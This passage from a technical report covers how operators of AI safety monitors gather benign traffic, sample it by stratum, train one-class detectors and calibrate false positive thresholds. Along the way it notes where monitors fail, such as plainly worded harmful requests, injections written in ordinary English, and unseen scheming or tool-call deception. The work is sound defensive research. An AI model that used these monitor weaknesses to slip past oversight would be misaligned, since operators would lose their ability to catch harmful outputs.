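Operators often cannot use their traffic freely even when they hold it. *CorrectGuard* (2026), a method for estimating whether a guardrail's decisions are correct, used 13 public datasets because the researchers had no labeled production data. They note that some production settings may not let even an automated evaluator read what the guardrail reads. To simulate unfamiliar traffic, they held out one whole dataset at a time and tested on it. This is a reasonable substitute, but the held-out data are still public data, not production traffic.

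*HE-Guardrail* (2026) describes the extreme case, a guardrail for encrypted inference, where the server computes on prompts and answers that it cannot read. The operator of such a service could not collect a readable benign sample, so users would have to donate one.

More often an operator may use the text after removing personal details, as Google did for its probes, though this changes the data a little. If the operator also removes passwords and access keys, a monitor that looks for leaked credentials will get no examples of people handling them harmlessly.

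An operator that deletes conversations after 30 days cannot relabel last year's sample after a policy change, or check whether a rise in flags comes from new users or from changes in how existing users behave. If its contracts with some business customers prohibit storing their data, the sample will exclude those customers, who may be the ones whose legitimate work looks most alarming, such as security firms.

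In shadow deployment, a monitor can record a score for each item without keeping the text. The operator can use these scores to set a threshold that flags 0.1% of traffic, but nobody can later check whether the flagged items were harmful.

*Clio* (2024) describes another partial answer, an Anthropic system that summarizes how people use an AI model without showing analysts their conversations. The system extracts features such as each conversation's topic, groups similar conversations, and has a model write a title and description for each group while leaving out private information. It then arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

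In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Anthropic used Clio to match conversations to tasks in O\*NET, the US government's catalog of occupations. Matching Clio's groups of conversations gave similar results to matching single conversations for questions such as which occupations account for more use. An operator could use figures like these to decide how much of a benign sample should be chemistry or legal work. However, the figures describe the task rather than the person, so a student's chemistry homework may count toward chemists.

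Clio cannot supply the individual conversations that a monitor needs for training and testing. It also hides the rare uses that cause many false positives. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from Clio's output, explains that the system removes groups with few conversations or users, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations. Suppose 1 conversation in 50,000 is a toxicologist's question about lethal doses. A run over a million conversations would contain about 20 of them, too few to appear as a group at that threshold. The operator would need to analyze about 2.5 million conversations to reach 50, and even then the system might group them under general chemistry.

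### Where published detectors get their benign examples

If researchers neglect benign traffic, the papers that introduce and test detectors should cover many kinds of attack but only a few convenient sets of harmless text. Seven papers describe both in enough detail to compare. Besides those already discussed, they are *DARWIN* (2026), which trains an attacker and a guardrail against each other; *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which introduces MTK; *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), which tests fifteen detectors of prompt injection; and *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which is about the guardrail of the security company Sangfor.

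| Work | Harmful side | Benign side |
|---|---|---|
| Mohammad and Bayazıt | 8 benchmarks | Alpaca, BBH, Codex, GSM8K, MMLU, MTBench, TruthQA |
| *DARWIN* | 9 benchmarks | 6 question-answering sets, harmless parts of XSTest and JailbreakBench |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 jailbreak attacks | Dolly, non-toxic ToxicChat, OR-Bench |
| Tehabsim and colleagues | 12 jailbreak families | Dolly, ToxicChat, WildChat, OR-Bench |
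| Liu | 8 attack templates, 62 further attacks, and the benchmark BIPIA | Outputs of agents' tools, BIPIA's clean texts, README files, emails, web pages |
| *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* | 6 kinds from production, 3 published attacks | Production traffic that the guardrail wrongly flagged, plus written near misses |
| Kramár and colleagues | 5 kinds of attack data | 4 kinds, including traffic from two products |

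(XSTest and OR-Bench are collections of harmless prompts that sound dangerous; XSTest also includes some truly unsafe ones. JailbreakBench pairs harmful requests with harmless ones.)

Benign datasets are almost as numerous as harmful ones. *DARWIN* has eight benign sets and nine harmful ones, and Mohammad and Bayazıt have seven and eight. However, all six question-answering sets in *DARWIN* are academic tests, and where a question has answer choices, the researchers put the question and its choices into a single prompt, so the prompts are unlike what most people write to a chatbot.

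The seven sets for HERALD have a similar bias. BBH consists of difficult reasoning puzzles, Codex of code, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions, and TruthQA of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Only Alpaca and the small chat benchmark MTBench look much like requests to an assistant. HERALD flagged an average of 1.1% to 1.4% of prompts across the seven sets. An operator whose traffic resembled Alpaca would see a false positive rate 2.6 to 4.4 times that average. Several of the eight harmfulness benchmarks, including XSTest, ToxicChat and WildGuardMix, also contain benign prompts. But for those benchmarks the paper reports F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from which the false positive rate cannot be recovered.

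Smaller studies do the same. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) takes its benign prompts from three collections for testing the quality of chat models. *HE-Guardrail* uses 805 prompts from one such collection, AlpacaEval, and 1,000 from OR-Bench. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) uses only 50 benign prompts, all in English. With a sample that small, the true false positive rate could still be nearly 6% even if the test produced no false positives. *BELLS-O* (2026), which compares commercial and open monitors, reports detection rates for every jailbreak and injection dataset, but false positive rates only for the three jailbreak and two injection datasets that have benign prompts.

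Zhang and colleagues take a middle approach. Their main tests of MTK use real people's prompts, except those labelled toxic, and they add prompts that sound dangerous. But they set thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly when they compare MTK with other detectors under attack.

To collect tool outputs that were certainly benign, Liu took two agent benchmarks that include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, and ran those calls with no model or attacker present. This gave 339 outputs from one benchmark and 1,533 from the other, and no one had to judge whether each was benign. The outputs also exposed errors that tests on ordinary text would have missed. ProtectAI v2, a widely used detector, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% and 66.9% of the tool outputs from the two benchmarks. Another detector classified the message "Password updated." as an attack with complete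 certainty.

Sangfor's test sets contain 4,288 benign and 5,231 harmful items in the six categories that come from production. The benign items are the guardrail's past mistakes and, where there were too few of those, near misses that staff wrote. They are very useful for checking whether a new version repeats old errors, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it errs on all traffic, because they leave out the traffic that the old version handled correctly.

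So the complaint holds only in a narrower form. Many researchers test on benign data, often on several sets, but they choose the sets for convenience, and the sets provide little information about users. Access is part of the reason, since Google, Anthropic and Sangfor sampled traffic from their own products, which most academic groups cannot do. But WildChat and ToxicChat are free to download, and only some of the groups used them to measure false positives, so access is not the full explanation. These papers are not a random sample of the field, so we cannot tell from them how common either practice is.

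### Drawing a stratified sample

An operator that can use its own traffic should not simply take a random slice of it. A slice large enough to estimate the overall FPR may contain almost nobody from the small groups where false positives concentrate. Stratified sampling divides traffic into groups, called strata, and takes enough from each. Four divisions have evidence behind them:

- **Product.** Liu's results show that a detector can be quiet on emails and hopeless on tool outputs. Chat, coding agents and business integrations need separate samples.
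- **Language.** Many public sets are mostly or entirely English. Mohammad and Bayazıt advise operators working in other languages to validate HERALD on their own data.
- **Length.** Short prompts did not predict how Google's probes would behave on very long ones.
- **Profession.** Anthropic's first safeguard caused a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Security and medicine are likely to have the same problem with other monitors.

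The work then goes roughly as follows.

1. Write down what the policy permits and which harms this particular monitor covers. Fix the unit as well, so that a monitor of single commands gets a sample of commands and not of conversations.

2. Estimate each stratum's share of traffic. Product, language and length are easy to compute from logs without anyone reading them. Profession usually has to come from the topic, through a Clio-style analysis or a classifier, and will be rough.

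3. Set a minimum for each stratum. If a monitor flags none of n independent benign items, its FPR is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 3,000 items without a flag support a claim of 0.1%. With four products, ten languages, three lengths and five professions, there are 600 combinations, and 3,000 items from each would come to 1.8 million. Sampling each division separately is far cheaper. Every item has a product, a language, a length and a profession, so a well-chosen 30,000 could give each of the 22 strata its 3,000. The operator can then add particular combinations that look risky, such as long security sessions with a coding agent. Items from the same user are not independent, so each stratum should draw on many users.

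4. Have people check the labels where it matters. They should read the highest-scoring items, since those decide both the threshold and the measured FPR. The top 1% of 30,000 is only 300 items. A harmful item with a low score does little damage, because it only adds one to a large denominator. If the operator is comparing several monitors, reviewers need to read the top items from each.

5. Divide the sample into training, calibration and test data by user, so that one person's habits do not appear in all three. Holding back one product for the test, as Google did, gives a harder check.

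6. Weight the results. The overall rate is

FPR = w₁ × FPR₁ + w₂ × FPR₂ + …,

where each w is a stratum's share of benign traffic. This formula needs strata that do not overlap, such as the professions, with every item in exactly one. Suppose security professionals send 1% of traffic and the monitor flags 5% of their benign requests, but only 0.02% of everyone else's. The overall FPR is about 0.07%. An unweighted average of two equally large samples would give 2.5%, and the overall figure alone would conceal that one group has a rate 250 times as high as the rest. The operator should report both the total and the strata.

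Some strata will stay empty because a contract or privacy rule prevents the operator from sampling the traffic. Contractors from the relevant profession can write prompts as substitutes, or customers can agree to donate sessions. The operator should report results on these substitutes separately, because including them in the weighted total would give the false impression that those strata had been sampled.

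## Training a detector on benign examples alone

A carefully chosen benign sample can be used to train a detector as well as to set a threshold. A one-class detector learns from benign examples alone and flags whatever departs from them, so nobody has to list the attacks in advance. This is useful because attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks and because real examples of some harms, such as overeager actions by agents, are scarce.

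An operator who trains a detector on benign examples alone has to assume that harmful items look unlike benign ones. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) makes a strong version of this assumption, that adversarial prompts work by deviating from natural language and so must be unusual. That is plausible for a jailbreak that ends in a string of random-looking characters, but less so for a plain request for a phishing email, which may differ from a request for a marketing email in little more than its purpose.

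### Four ways to measure what is unusual

Suppose an operator records the length of each request to a chatbot and the length of the reply. Requests average 100 words with a standard deviation of 20, and replies average 300 words with a standard deviation of 50. Longer requests usually get longer replies, and the correlation between the two lengths is 0.8.

Exchange A has a request of 140 words and a reply of 400. Exchange B also has a request of 140 words, but a reply of only 200. In both exchanges, each number is two standard deviations from its average, so by ordinary (Euclidean) distance A and B are equally unusual. But A fits the pattern of long requests with long replies, and B doesn't. **Mahalanobis distance** takes the pattern into account. If z₁ and z₂ are the two deviations in standard deviations and ρ is the correlation, then

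D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

This gives a distance D of 2.1 for A and 6.3 for B. If the benign data follow a two-dimensional bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), a threshold of about 3.0 flags 1% of them. With that threshold, the detector flags B and passes A.

B may just be someone who wanted a short answer. But a 100-word request for instructions to make a nerve agent, with a 300-word reply, has a distance of zero. Better measurements than length make such errors less common, but the detector still has no information about harm.

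Correcting for correlation can matter a lot on real text. Ganguly and colleagues converted 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Euclidean distance from the average safe embedding separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.733. Mahalanobis distance, which corrects for correlation, reached 0.944.

A single bell curve, or Gaussian, is a poor fit if the service has several kinds of use. Suppose half of the users paste in documents of about 1,000 words and get summaries of about 100, while the other half send requests of about 100 words and get replies of about 300. The average exchange has a request of 550 words and a reply of 200. Almost no real exchange looks like that, yet a single Gaussian peaks there, so such an exchange would count as the most typical. A **Gaussian mixture** fits several bell curves, here one for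 each kind of use, and gives an item a high score if it lies where all of them are low.

A **one-class SVM** (support vector machine) draws a boundary around most of the benign points. The boundary can curve, so it can enclose both kinds of use and leave out the gap between them. The operator sets the largest share of training examples that may fall outside, say 5%. A new item's score depends on which side of the boundary it falls on and how far it is from the boundary.

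**Deep SVDD** (support vector data description) trains a neural network to give benign items new coordinates close to one fixed center. An item's score is its squared distance from that center. In the example, the network could learn to move both kinds of use to the same place. But the training data contains no harmful items, so nothing stops the network from moving those there too.

### Finding structure in a model's internal states

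Distances become harder to estimate as the number of measurements grows. LLaMA3 8B, an open model from Meta, represents each token with 4,096 numbers at each layer, so their covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) argue that one-class detection can still work because similar inputs activate a small, largely shared set of concepts in the model, a property they call local sparsity.

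Their simpler method, FreqMask-KM, works as follows.

1. The model answers the prompt, and the detector takes the model's internal state at the last token of the answer. The score is therefore available only when the answer is complete.

2. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that the researchers train on safe data, converts this state into 16,384 features. Its training penalizes active features, so nearly all of them are zero for any one input. On LLaMA3, an average of 66 are active.

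3. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, divides the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters, depending on the model, and computes the average of each cluster as its center.

4. A mask keeps the features that are active most often across all the safe examples. It keeps 25 to 400 features, again depending on the model.

5. The detector finds the center nearest to the new item x and adds up the differences on the masked features:

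s(x) = Σ |zⱼ(x) − μⱼ|,

where zⱼ(x) is the strength of feature j for the new item and μⱼ is its value at the center.

A more elaborate version, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns a separate mask for each cluster and, on most of the models, a small adjustment to the autoencoder. It scores a response by the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the internal state from the masked features. This error should be larger for a response unlike the safe ones in its cluster.

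There is direct evidence that safe data have a simple local structure. On LLaMA3, 72 directions account for 90% of the variation across all the safe examples, but 22 are enough in the median cluster when only that cluster's most frequent features are used. It is less clear that this structure explains the detectors' success. On the five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the two new methods have average AUROCs of 0.904 and 0.909, compared with 0.903 for an ordinary Gaussian mixture on the raw internal states and 0.893 for Mahalanobis distance. Giving FreqMask-KM a different frequency mask for each cluster, which is closer to the idea of local sparsity, reduced its AUROC to 0.790.

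Chen and colleagues suggest that any successful method exploits local sparsity, at least implicitly. That could explain why the older methods do about as well, but it also makes the explanation hard to test by comparing methods.

The paper also proves a theorem about how many safe examples FreqMask-KM needs. The theorem compares the fitted detector with an ideal one that has the exact centers and mask for the whole population of safe inputs. With n safe examples, K clusters of similar size and at most s varying features per cluster, the sampling error shrinks roughly as √(Ks/n). The number of examples needed to find the mask grows only logarithmically with the total number of autoencoder features. Clustering errors appear as separate terms, which the theorem does not bound. The theorem covers only decisions on safe data. The paper notes that whether distance from safe data identifies harmful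 items also depends on what the harmful items are like.

### How much the detectors caught

Chen and colleagues tested six models with about 206,000 safe examples for each. They fitted the detectors on 80% of these and held out the rest. They also used about 314,000 unsafe examples in three categories: harmful requests from BeaverTails, hateful language from ToxiGen, and attacks from HarmBench by eight methods. For comparison, they trained a supervised probe on both safe and unsafe examples. The figures below are averages over the three categories, and each one-class figure is for the method that did best on that model.

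| Model | AUROC, best one-class | AUROC, supervised | TPR at 5% FPR, best one-class | TPR at 5% FPR, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 (FreqMask-KM) | 0.993 | 69.4% (one-class SVM) | 96.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.937 (FreqMask-KM) | 0.972 | 45.7% (FreqMask-KM) | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.942 (Gaussian mixture) | 0.993 | 63.9% (Gaussian mixture) | 95.7% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.925 (Gaussian mixture) | 0.990 | 72.5% (Gaussian mixture) | 94.8% |
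| Gemma 4 26B | 0.904 (LearnedMask-LoRA) | 0.983 | 64.2% (LearnedMask-LoRA) | 94.2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.794 (LearnedMask-LoRA) | 0.982 | 35.9% (LearnedMask-LoRA) | 87.6% |

The best one-class method and the supervised probe have similar AUROCs but different detection rates. On the five larger models, the one-class method misses between 27% and 54% of harmful items, while the probe misses 4% to 10%. LLaMA3 has the second-highest one-class AUROC in the table but the second-lowest one-class detection rate. Deep SVDD performed poorly, with AUROCs between 0.389 and 0.665.

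An FPR of 5% is far too high for a monitor that refuses requests or alerts people. It could be acceptable in the first stage of a cascade, but if that stage misses a quarter to a half of harmful items, the whole system can catch at most half to three quarters of them.

The supervised probe has an advantage here because it trained on the same three categories that appear in the test. The comparison does not include a new kind of harm, which is the situation one-class detection is meant for.

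The one-class methods also relied partly on unsafe data. The safe examples include the models' refusals of HarmBench attacks, so the researchers needed the attacks to produce them. They also chose settings such as the number of clusters by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples to compute. AUROC varies widely with these settings. On Ministral, FreqMask-KM has an AUROC of 0.914 with 50 clusters but about 0.77 with 25 or 100. On Qwen3 with 100 clusters, a mask of 200 features gives 0.915, while a mask of 50 gives 0.378, which is worse than guessing.

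The researchers chose the layer by a rule of thumb instead of by AUROC, and the choice worked well on LLaMA3. Against HarmBench attacks, layer 25 gave an AUROC of 0.956 and layer 24 gave 0.799. An operator with only benign data could not have measured this difference.

Detection may be hard because safe and unsafe responses in a cluster differ mainly in how strongly they activate the same features. Chen and colleagues compared the masked features active in most of a cluster's safe responses with those active in most of its unsafe responses. On every model, the median overlap between the two sets was at least 94%.

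The false positives are also spread unevenly across clusters. On LLaMA3, 98 clusters contain at least ten safe examples. The threshold that flags 5% of safe examples overall flags none in 71 of these clusters and more than half in 7.

### Benign requests from new domains

Chen and colleagues built their safe set from much the same convenient material as other researchers: math problems, coding exercises, exam questions, Alpaca and the harmless parts of safety benchmarks. One-class detection ought to involve the most care in choosing benign data, because the detector learns from nothing else. The held-out safe examples come from the same sources as the training data, so the 5% in the table above is an FPR on familiar material.

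The researchers tested unfamiliar material by adding 10,042 items from HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a short passage, and 43,835 from the helpful part of HH-RLHF, in which people ask a chat assistant for help. They kept the threshold that flags 5% of familiar safe items. The table gives the results for FreqMask-KM before and after a repair described below.

| Model | FPR on new domains, before | After | TPR on all unsafe items, before | After |
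|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 73.0% | 1.2% | 5.1% | 84.0% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 15.5% | 1.5% | 13.7% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 12.3% | 4.1% | 29.5% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.2% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 92.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

Requests for help are common, yet before the repair the detector flagged most of the new benign items on four of the six models. If a tenth of a service's benign traffic came from such domains, the overall FPR with Gemma would be 10.7% instead of 5%. On four models, the AUROC with the new domains included was below 0.5 or barely above it, meaning the detector ranked harmful items as about as unusual as new benign ones, or less unusual.

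The TPRs in this table are calculated over all the unsafe items pooled, so the largest category counts most, whereas the earlier table weights the three categories equally. A detector can evidently have a respectable average over categories and still miss nearly every item in the pool.

The repair adjusts the score separately in each cluster c:

g(x) = a_c × s(x) + b_c.

Chen and colleagues fit each cluster's two numbers, a_c and b_c, by logistic regression on half of the familiar safe data, 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new benign data. For clusters with few labeled examples, the fit stays close to an adjustment fitted to all clusters together. This works because harmful items and new benign items are concentrated in different clusters. On every model, 2 to 9 clusters hold half of the harmful items, and 1 to 3 other clusters hold half of the new benign ones. The adjustment can therefore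 lower scores in the clusters where new benign items are concentrated without lowering them in the clusters where harmful items are.

After the repair, FreqMask-KM flagged at most 4.1% of the new benign items, and LearnedMask-LoRA flagged at most 0.7%. A supervised probe flagged 1.7% to 7.0%. LearnedMask-LoRA also caught more harmful items than the probe on five of the six models. A detector built from a map of benign data and some labels can therefore match or outperform an ordinary classifier.

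But the repair uses unsafe labels, so the result is no longer purely one-class. One percent of 314,000 is about 3,100 harmful examples, roughly 60 times the 52 real overeager actions on which Anthropic tested auto mode. Far smaller samples also helped. With on the order of ten labeled examples of each kind, FreqMask-KM's AUROC rose to between 0.730 and 0.892, depending on the model.

On every model, harmful items lie closer to the center than safe ones in some clusters, which is the opposite of what the method assumes. The repair uses labels, so it can reverse the score in those clusters by making a_c negative. Benign data alone would never show that a reversal was needed.

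The benign examples added in the repair also come from the same two domains as the test. The low FPRs afterwards show that the detector can learn a domain once someone has noticed and sampled it, but a third domain might well start with an FPR as high as the first two did.

### Sommer and Paxson's case against anomaly detection

Network security had faced many of the same problems earlier. Researchers had published many systems that learn normal traffic and flag anomalies, but operators mostly used systems that look for known attacks. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why machine learning had so rarely succeeded in network security when it had succeeded in so many other fields.

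Part of their answer is that machine learning works best at recognizing things similar to those it has already seen, and it needs examples of every class it must tell apart. An anomaly detector has examples of only one class and has to treat everything else as the other class. The paper's title refers to this closed-world assumption.

They also argued that normal traffic is far more diverse than people expect. Even within one network, the volume of data, the length of connections and the mix of applications can change enormously over short periods. Unusual events are therefore common, and a detector trained on last week's traffic will keep flagging new ones.

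Errors also matter more in intrusion detection than in product recommendation. A bad recommendation does an online shop almost no harm, but an analyst has to investigate every false alarm about an intrusion, and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. In making this point, Sommer and Paxson built on Axelsson's argument about base rates.

Finally, they described a "semantic gap" between unusual and harmful activity. A detector may correctly report that a computer has sent far more data than usual, but the operator needs to know whether this is theft or a backup. Whether activity counts as harmful can also depend on local policy, since one organization may forbid file-sharing software that another allows.

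Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to choose a narrow task, learn which kinds of attack matter in that setting, and find out what the detector has actually learned. They did not conclude that machine learning was useless for security.

### Which objections apply to language models

The diversity of normal traffic is at least as serious a problem for a general chatbot as for a network. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) combined a guard model, a classifier trained on both safe and unsafe conversations, with detectors trained on safe conversations alone. They set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, then tested 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of these on its own, but 98.4% when combined with Mahalanobis distance, one of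 the detectors trained only on safe conversations.

Adding just 20 benign Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis detector reduced this to 7.6%, without making the detector worse at catching harmful conversations. Unlike Chen and colleagues' repair, this one needs no unsafe labels, but the operator has to know which language is missing. The 7.6% is also still well above the target of 1%.

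*Trust The Typical* appears to contradict the Swahili result. Ganguly and colleagues trained their detector, T3, on about 40,000 safe prompts from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, a set of volunteer-written conversations. T3 converts each prompt into three embeddings, measures the prompt's position relative to its nearest neighbors in the safe data, and fits a Gaussian mixture or a one-class SVM to those measurements. The paper describes the training text as English only and reports nearly constant AUROCs across more than 14 languages.

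But only the harmful test prompts were in those languages. The benign ones came from a held-out part of the same safe collection. A detector that flagged every Japanese prompt would therefore do extremely well on the Japanese test. The Swahili result shows that a detector could realistically fail this way, and T3's test could not have detected it.

T3's other results illustrate the gap between unusual and harmful. Ganguly and colleagues report the FPR at the threshold that catches 95% of the harmful items. On OffensEval, which consists of tweets, the FPR of the one-class SVM version was 2.0%. Offensive tweets are harmful, but they also look nothing like instructions to an assistant, and the benign test prompts contain few if any tweets. When the harmful items looked more like ordinary requests, the FPR was much higher:

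| Harmful test set | FPR at 95% TPR, Gaussian mixture version | One-class SVM version |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| AdvBench | 15.8% | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 53.6% | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 59.0% | 68.0% |
| XSTest | 81.4% | 87.6% |

Supervised detectors also had high false positive rates (FPRs) on these sets. PolyGuard, one of the strongest in the comparison, had an FPR of at least 64% on all but the first. On OR-Bench's harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts, T3 had an FPR of 22% to 25%, compared with 14.8% for the best supervised model. T3 is therefore competitive on several benchmarks, but the results give little support to the claim that harmful requests must be atypical.

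The gap is probably narrower for language models than it was for networks. A language model's internal states carry information about meaning, whereas the size and duration of a network session reveal little about anyone's intentions. That may be why one-class methods reach an AUROC of 0.9. A one-class score doesn't explain why an exchange was flagged, but a second model can read the exchange alongside the policy and explain what is wrong with it. That would have been very difficult with a record of network packets.

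Another way to narrow the gap is to redefine what counts as familiar. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) looks for jailbreaks that depart from natural language, but it treats both 6,905 safe prompts and 12,233 known unsafe ones as familiar. A plainly worded harmful request is then familiar, and the ordinary classifier has to catch it. The anomaly score is needed only for the easier task of finding strange inputs. This is a sensible approach, but it gives up the main advantage of one-class detection, which is that nobody needs to collect unsafe examples.

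One-class methods have attracted less interest as a defense against prompt injection. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) finds that published defenses have converged on written rules, trained classifiers and signals built into the model itself. Where one-class detection does appear, it may be only a baseline. *PVDetector* (2026), which detects injections by looking for violations of an agent's policy, includes a baseline that scores how hard the user's input is for a language model to predict. The baseline's threshold is set using 100 benign examples and a target FPR of at most 1%. Even if none of the 100 exceeded the threshold, the true FPR could be about 3%. The baseline could also miss injections written in ordinary, predictable English, such as a line asking an assistant to forward the latest invoice.

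Supervised detectors also have trouble with unfamiliar benign text. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found that standard supervised probes flagged 41% to 80% of conversations that contained no injection, before they added better benign examples to the training data. The diversity of normal use is therefore a reason to collect better benign data for any detector, and only a partial reason to prefer a supervised one.

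The objection about the burden of errors depends on who handles them. In Sommer and Paxson's setting, a person investigated each alarm. A one-class detector could instead be the first stage of a cascade, where a false flag only uses extra computation. But if its flag rate jumped from 5% to 60% when a new group of users arrived, it could overload the second stage. Such a jump is less likely in a narrow service, such as an assistant that only answers billing questions or an agent with a fixed set of tools, because its range of normal behavior is much smaller than a general chatbot's. This fits Sommer and Paxson's advice to keep the task narrow.

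Their point that machine learning is better at recognizing the familiar also applies to supervised detectors, where it is an argument for one-class methods. Feng and colleagues left seven kinds of misbehavior out of the guard model's training data, including jailbreaks, scheming and deception about tool calls. At a false positive rate of 1%, a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations but an average of 38.8% of the unfamiliar kinds.

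They then added two scores that need only safe data: Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, which measures how poorly a model trained on safe conversations predicts the text. The average rose to 45.7%. Much of the gain came from jailbreaks, where detection rose from 46.3% to 70.0%. Detection of insecure code went from zero to 0.6%, presumably because insecure code looks so much like other code. Among Qwen2.5 models, the best combination based on a 1.5-billion-parameter model did at least as well on average as a guard model more than 20 times as large that didn't use these scores.

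A one-class score can help a supervised monitor, but it also produces more false positives on unfamiliar benign use. Chen and colleagues advise against relying on it alone because they worry that an operator who gets too many false positives will raise the threshold until the false positives stop, and so miss more harmful items than a well-calibrated classifier would.

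## Setting the threshold and measuring the realized false positive rate

An operator chooses the highest FPR it can accept and sets the threshold from a benign calibration set. The operator then has to measure the realized FPR on separate traffic, because it can differ from the target.

### From scores to a threshold

Suppose the operator can accept an FPR of 1% and has 200 benign prompts for calibration. The monitor scores all 200, and the operator sets the threshold at the second-highest score. The monitor then flags every new prompt that scores above the threshold.

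The second-highest score is the right threshold because a new benign prompt from the same source as the other 200 would exceed it with a probability of just under 1%. The new prompt is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking, and it exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two, which has a probability of 2/201. If the threshold were the third-highest score, exactly 1% of the calibration prompts would exceed it, but a new prompt would do so with a probability of 3/201, or about 1.5%.

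With n benign calibration items and a target false positive rate α, the threshold is the k-th highest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. Statisticians call this conformal calibration. It works for any distribution of scores, but it assumes that new benign items are exchangeable with the calibration items, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If k is zero, the calibration set is too small for the target. For example, a target of 0.05% needs at least 1,999 benign items.

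In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) apply this method to monitors for unwanted email. They train a monitor and choose its settings, freeze it, calibrate it on legitimate emails not used in the earlier steps, and then deploy it. If they calibrated it on emails it was trained on, it would probably give them unusually low scores, and the threshold would be too low for new emails. Any later change to the model or its prompt changes the scores, so the operator has to score a fresh calibration set and recompute the threshold.

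Thresholds are also harder to set for prompted classifiers because they tend to give round numbers. When Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that an email was phishing, it gave only 11 different values, and GPT-4o gave 10. The threshold has to fall between two of these values, so the FPR can change only in jumps. With a target FPR of 1%, choosing Claude's threshold on ordinary validation data gave an FPR of 4.0%. Conformal calibration lowered this to 0.8%, but detection fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, the FPR fell from 1.5% to 0.1% and detection fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. Averaging three GPT-4o answers per email gave 105 different values, and detection was then 73.2% at an FPR of 0.5%.

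Scores can also bunch together at the top of the scale. Karne calibrated gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that judges requests against a written policy, to flag 1% of benign prompts. The threshold was within a hundred-millionth of the maximum score, so numerical noise changed the verdict on 17% to 25% of requests from one run to the next.

### How chance affects the threshold

Conformal calibration guarantees the target false positive rate only on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, and an operator has just one. With 200 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold depends entirely on the two highest scores, which could be very different in another 200 prompts from the same source.

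If the prompts are independent and no scores are tied, a threshold set on 200 calibration prompts gives a realized FPR between 0.12% and 2.8% in 95% of draws. The range narrows to about 0.6% to 1.5% with 2,000 prompts and about 0.87% to 1.14% with 20,000.

Bista and colleagues measured this spread by repeatedly drawing sets of different sizes from their 2,000 legitimate calibration emails. For a monitor based on the small language model BERT, the realized FPR averaged 0.6% at every size. Its standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails, 0.3 with 500 and 0.2 with 1,000. It was zero with all 2,000 because every draw was then the same set. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 legitimate examples. That is reasonable for a 1% target but too few to set any threshold for a 0.05% target.

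Chen and colleagues give a formal bound. With m independent calibration items, the realized FPR exceeds the target by at most

√(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 200 items and 95% confidence, this margin is 9.6 percentage points, so a threshold set for 1% could have an FPR of up to 10.6%. Reducing the margin to 0.05 percentage points would take about 7.4 million items. The bound is so loose because it has to hold for every possible threshold at once, while estimates of very low rates vary much less than estimates near 50%. The 2.8% calculated above is a more realistic upper limit for 200 prompts.

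### How much traffic a measured rate needs

The next step is to run the monitor on benign items that were not used to set the threshold. If the true FPR is p, the probability of no flags among n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which explains the limit used earlier for stratified samples. If the monitor flags none of 6,000 benign items, the FPR is therefore at most about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. One flag raises this limit to about 0.08%.

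An upper limit on the false positive rate (FPR) may be enough to approve a monitor. To compare two monitors or predict the number of false flags, an operator needs an estimate of the rate, and its precision depends on how many false flags the test contains. With k false flags, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√k times the estimate. Estimating the rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 384 false flags, which at an FPR of 0.05% requires roughly 770,000 benign items.

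| Goal | True FPR 1% | True FPR 0.1% | True FPR 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, if no item is flagged | 300 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Estimate to within half | 1,500 | 15,000 | 31,000 |
| Estimate to within a fifth | 9,500 | 96,000 | 190,000 |
| Estimate to within a tenth | 38,000 | 380,000 | 770,000 |

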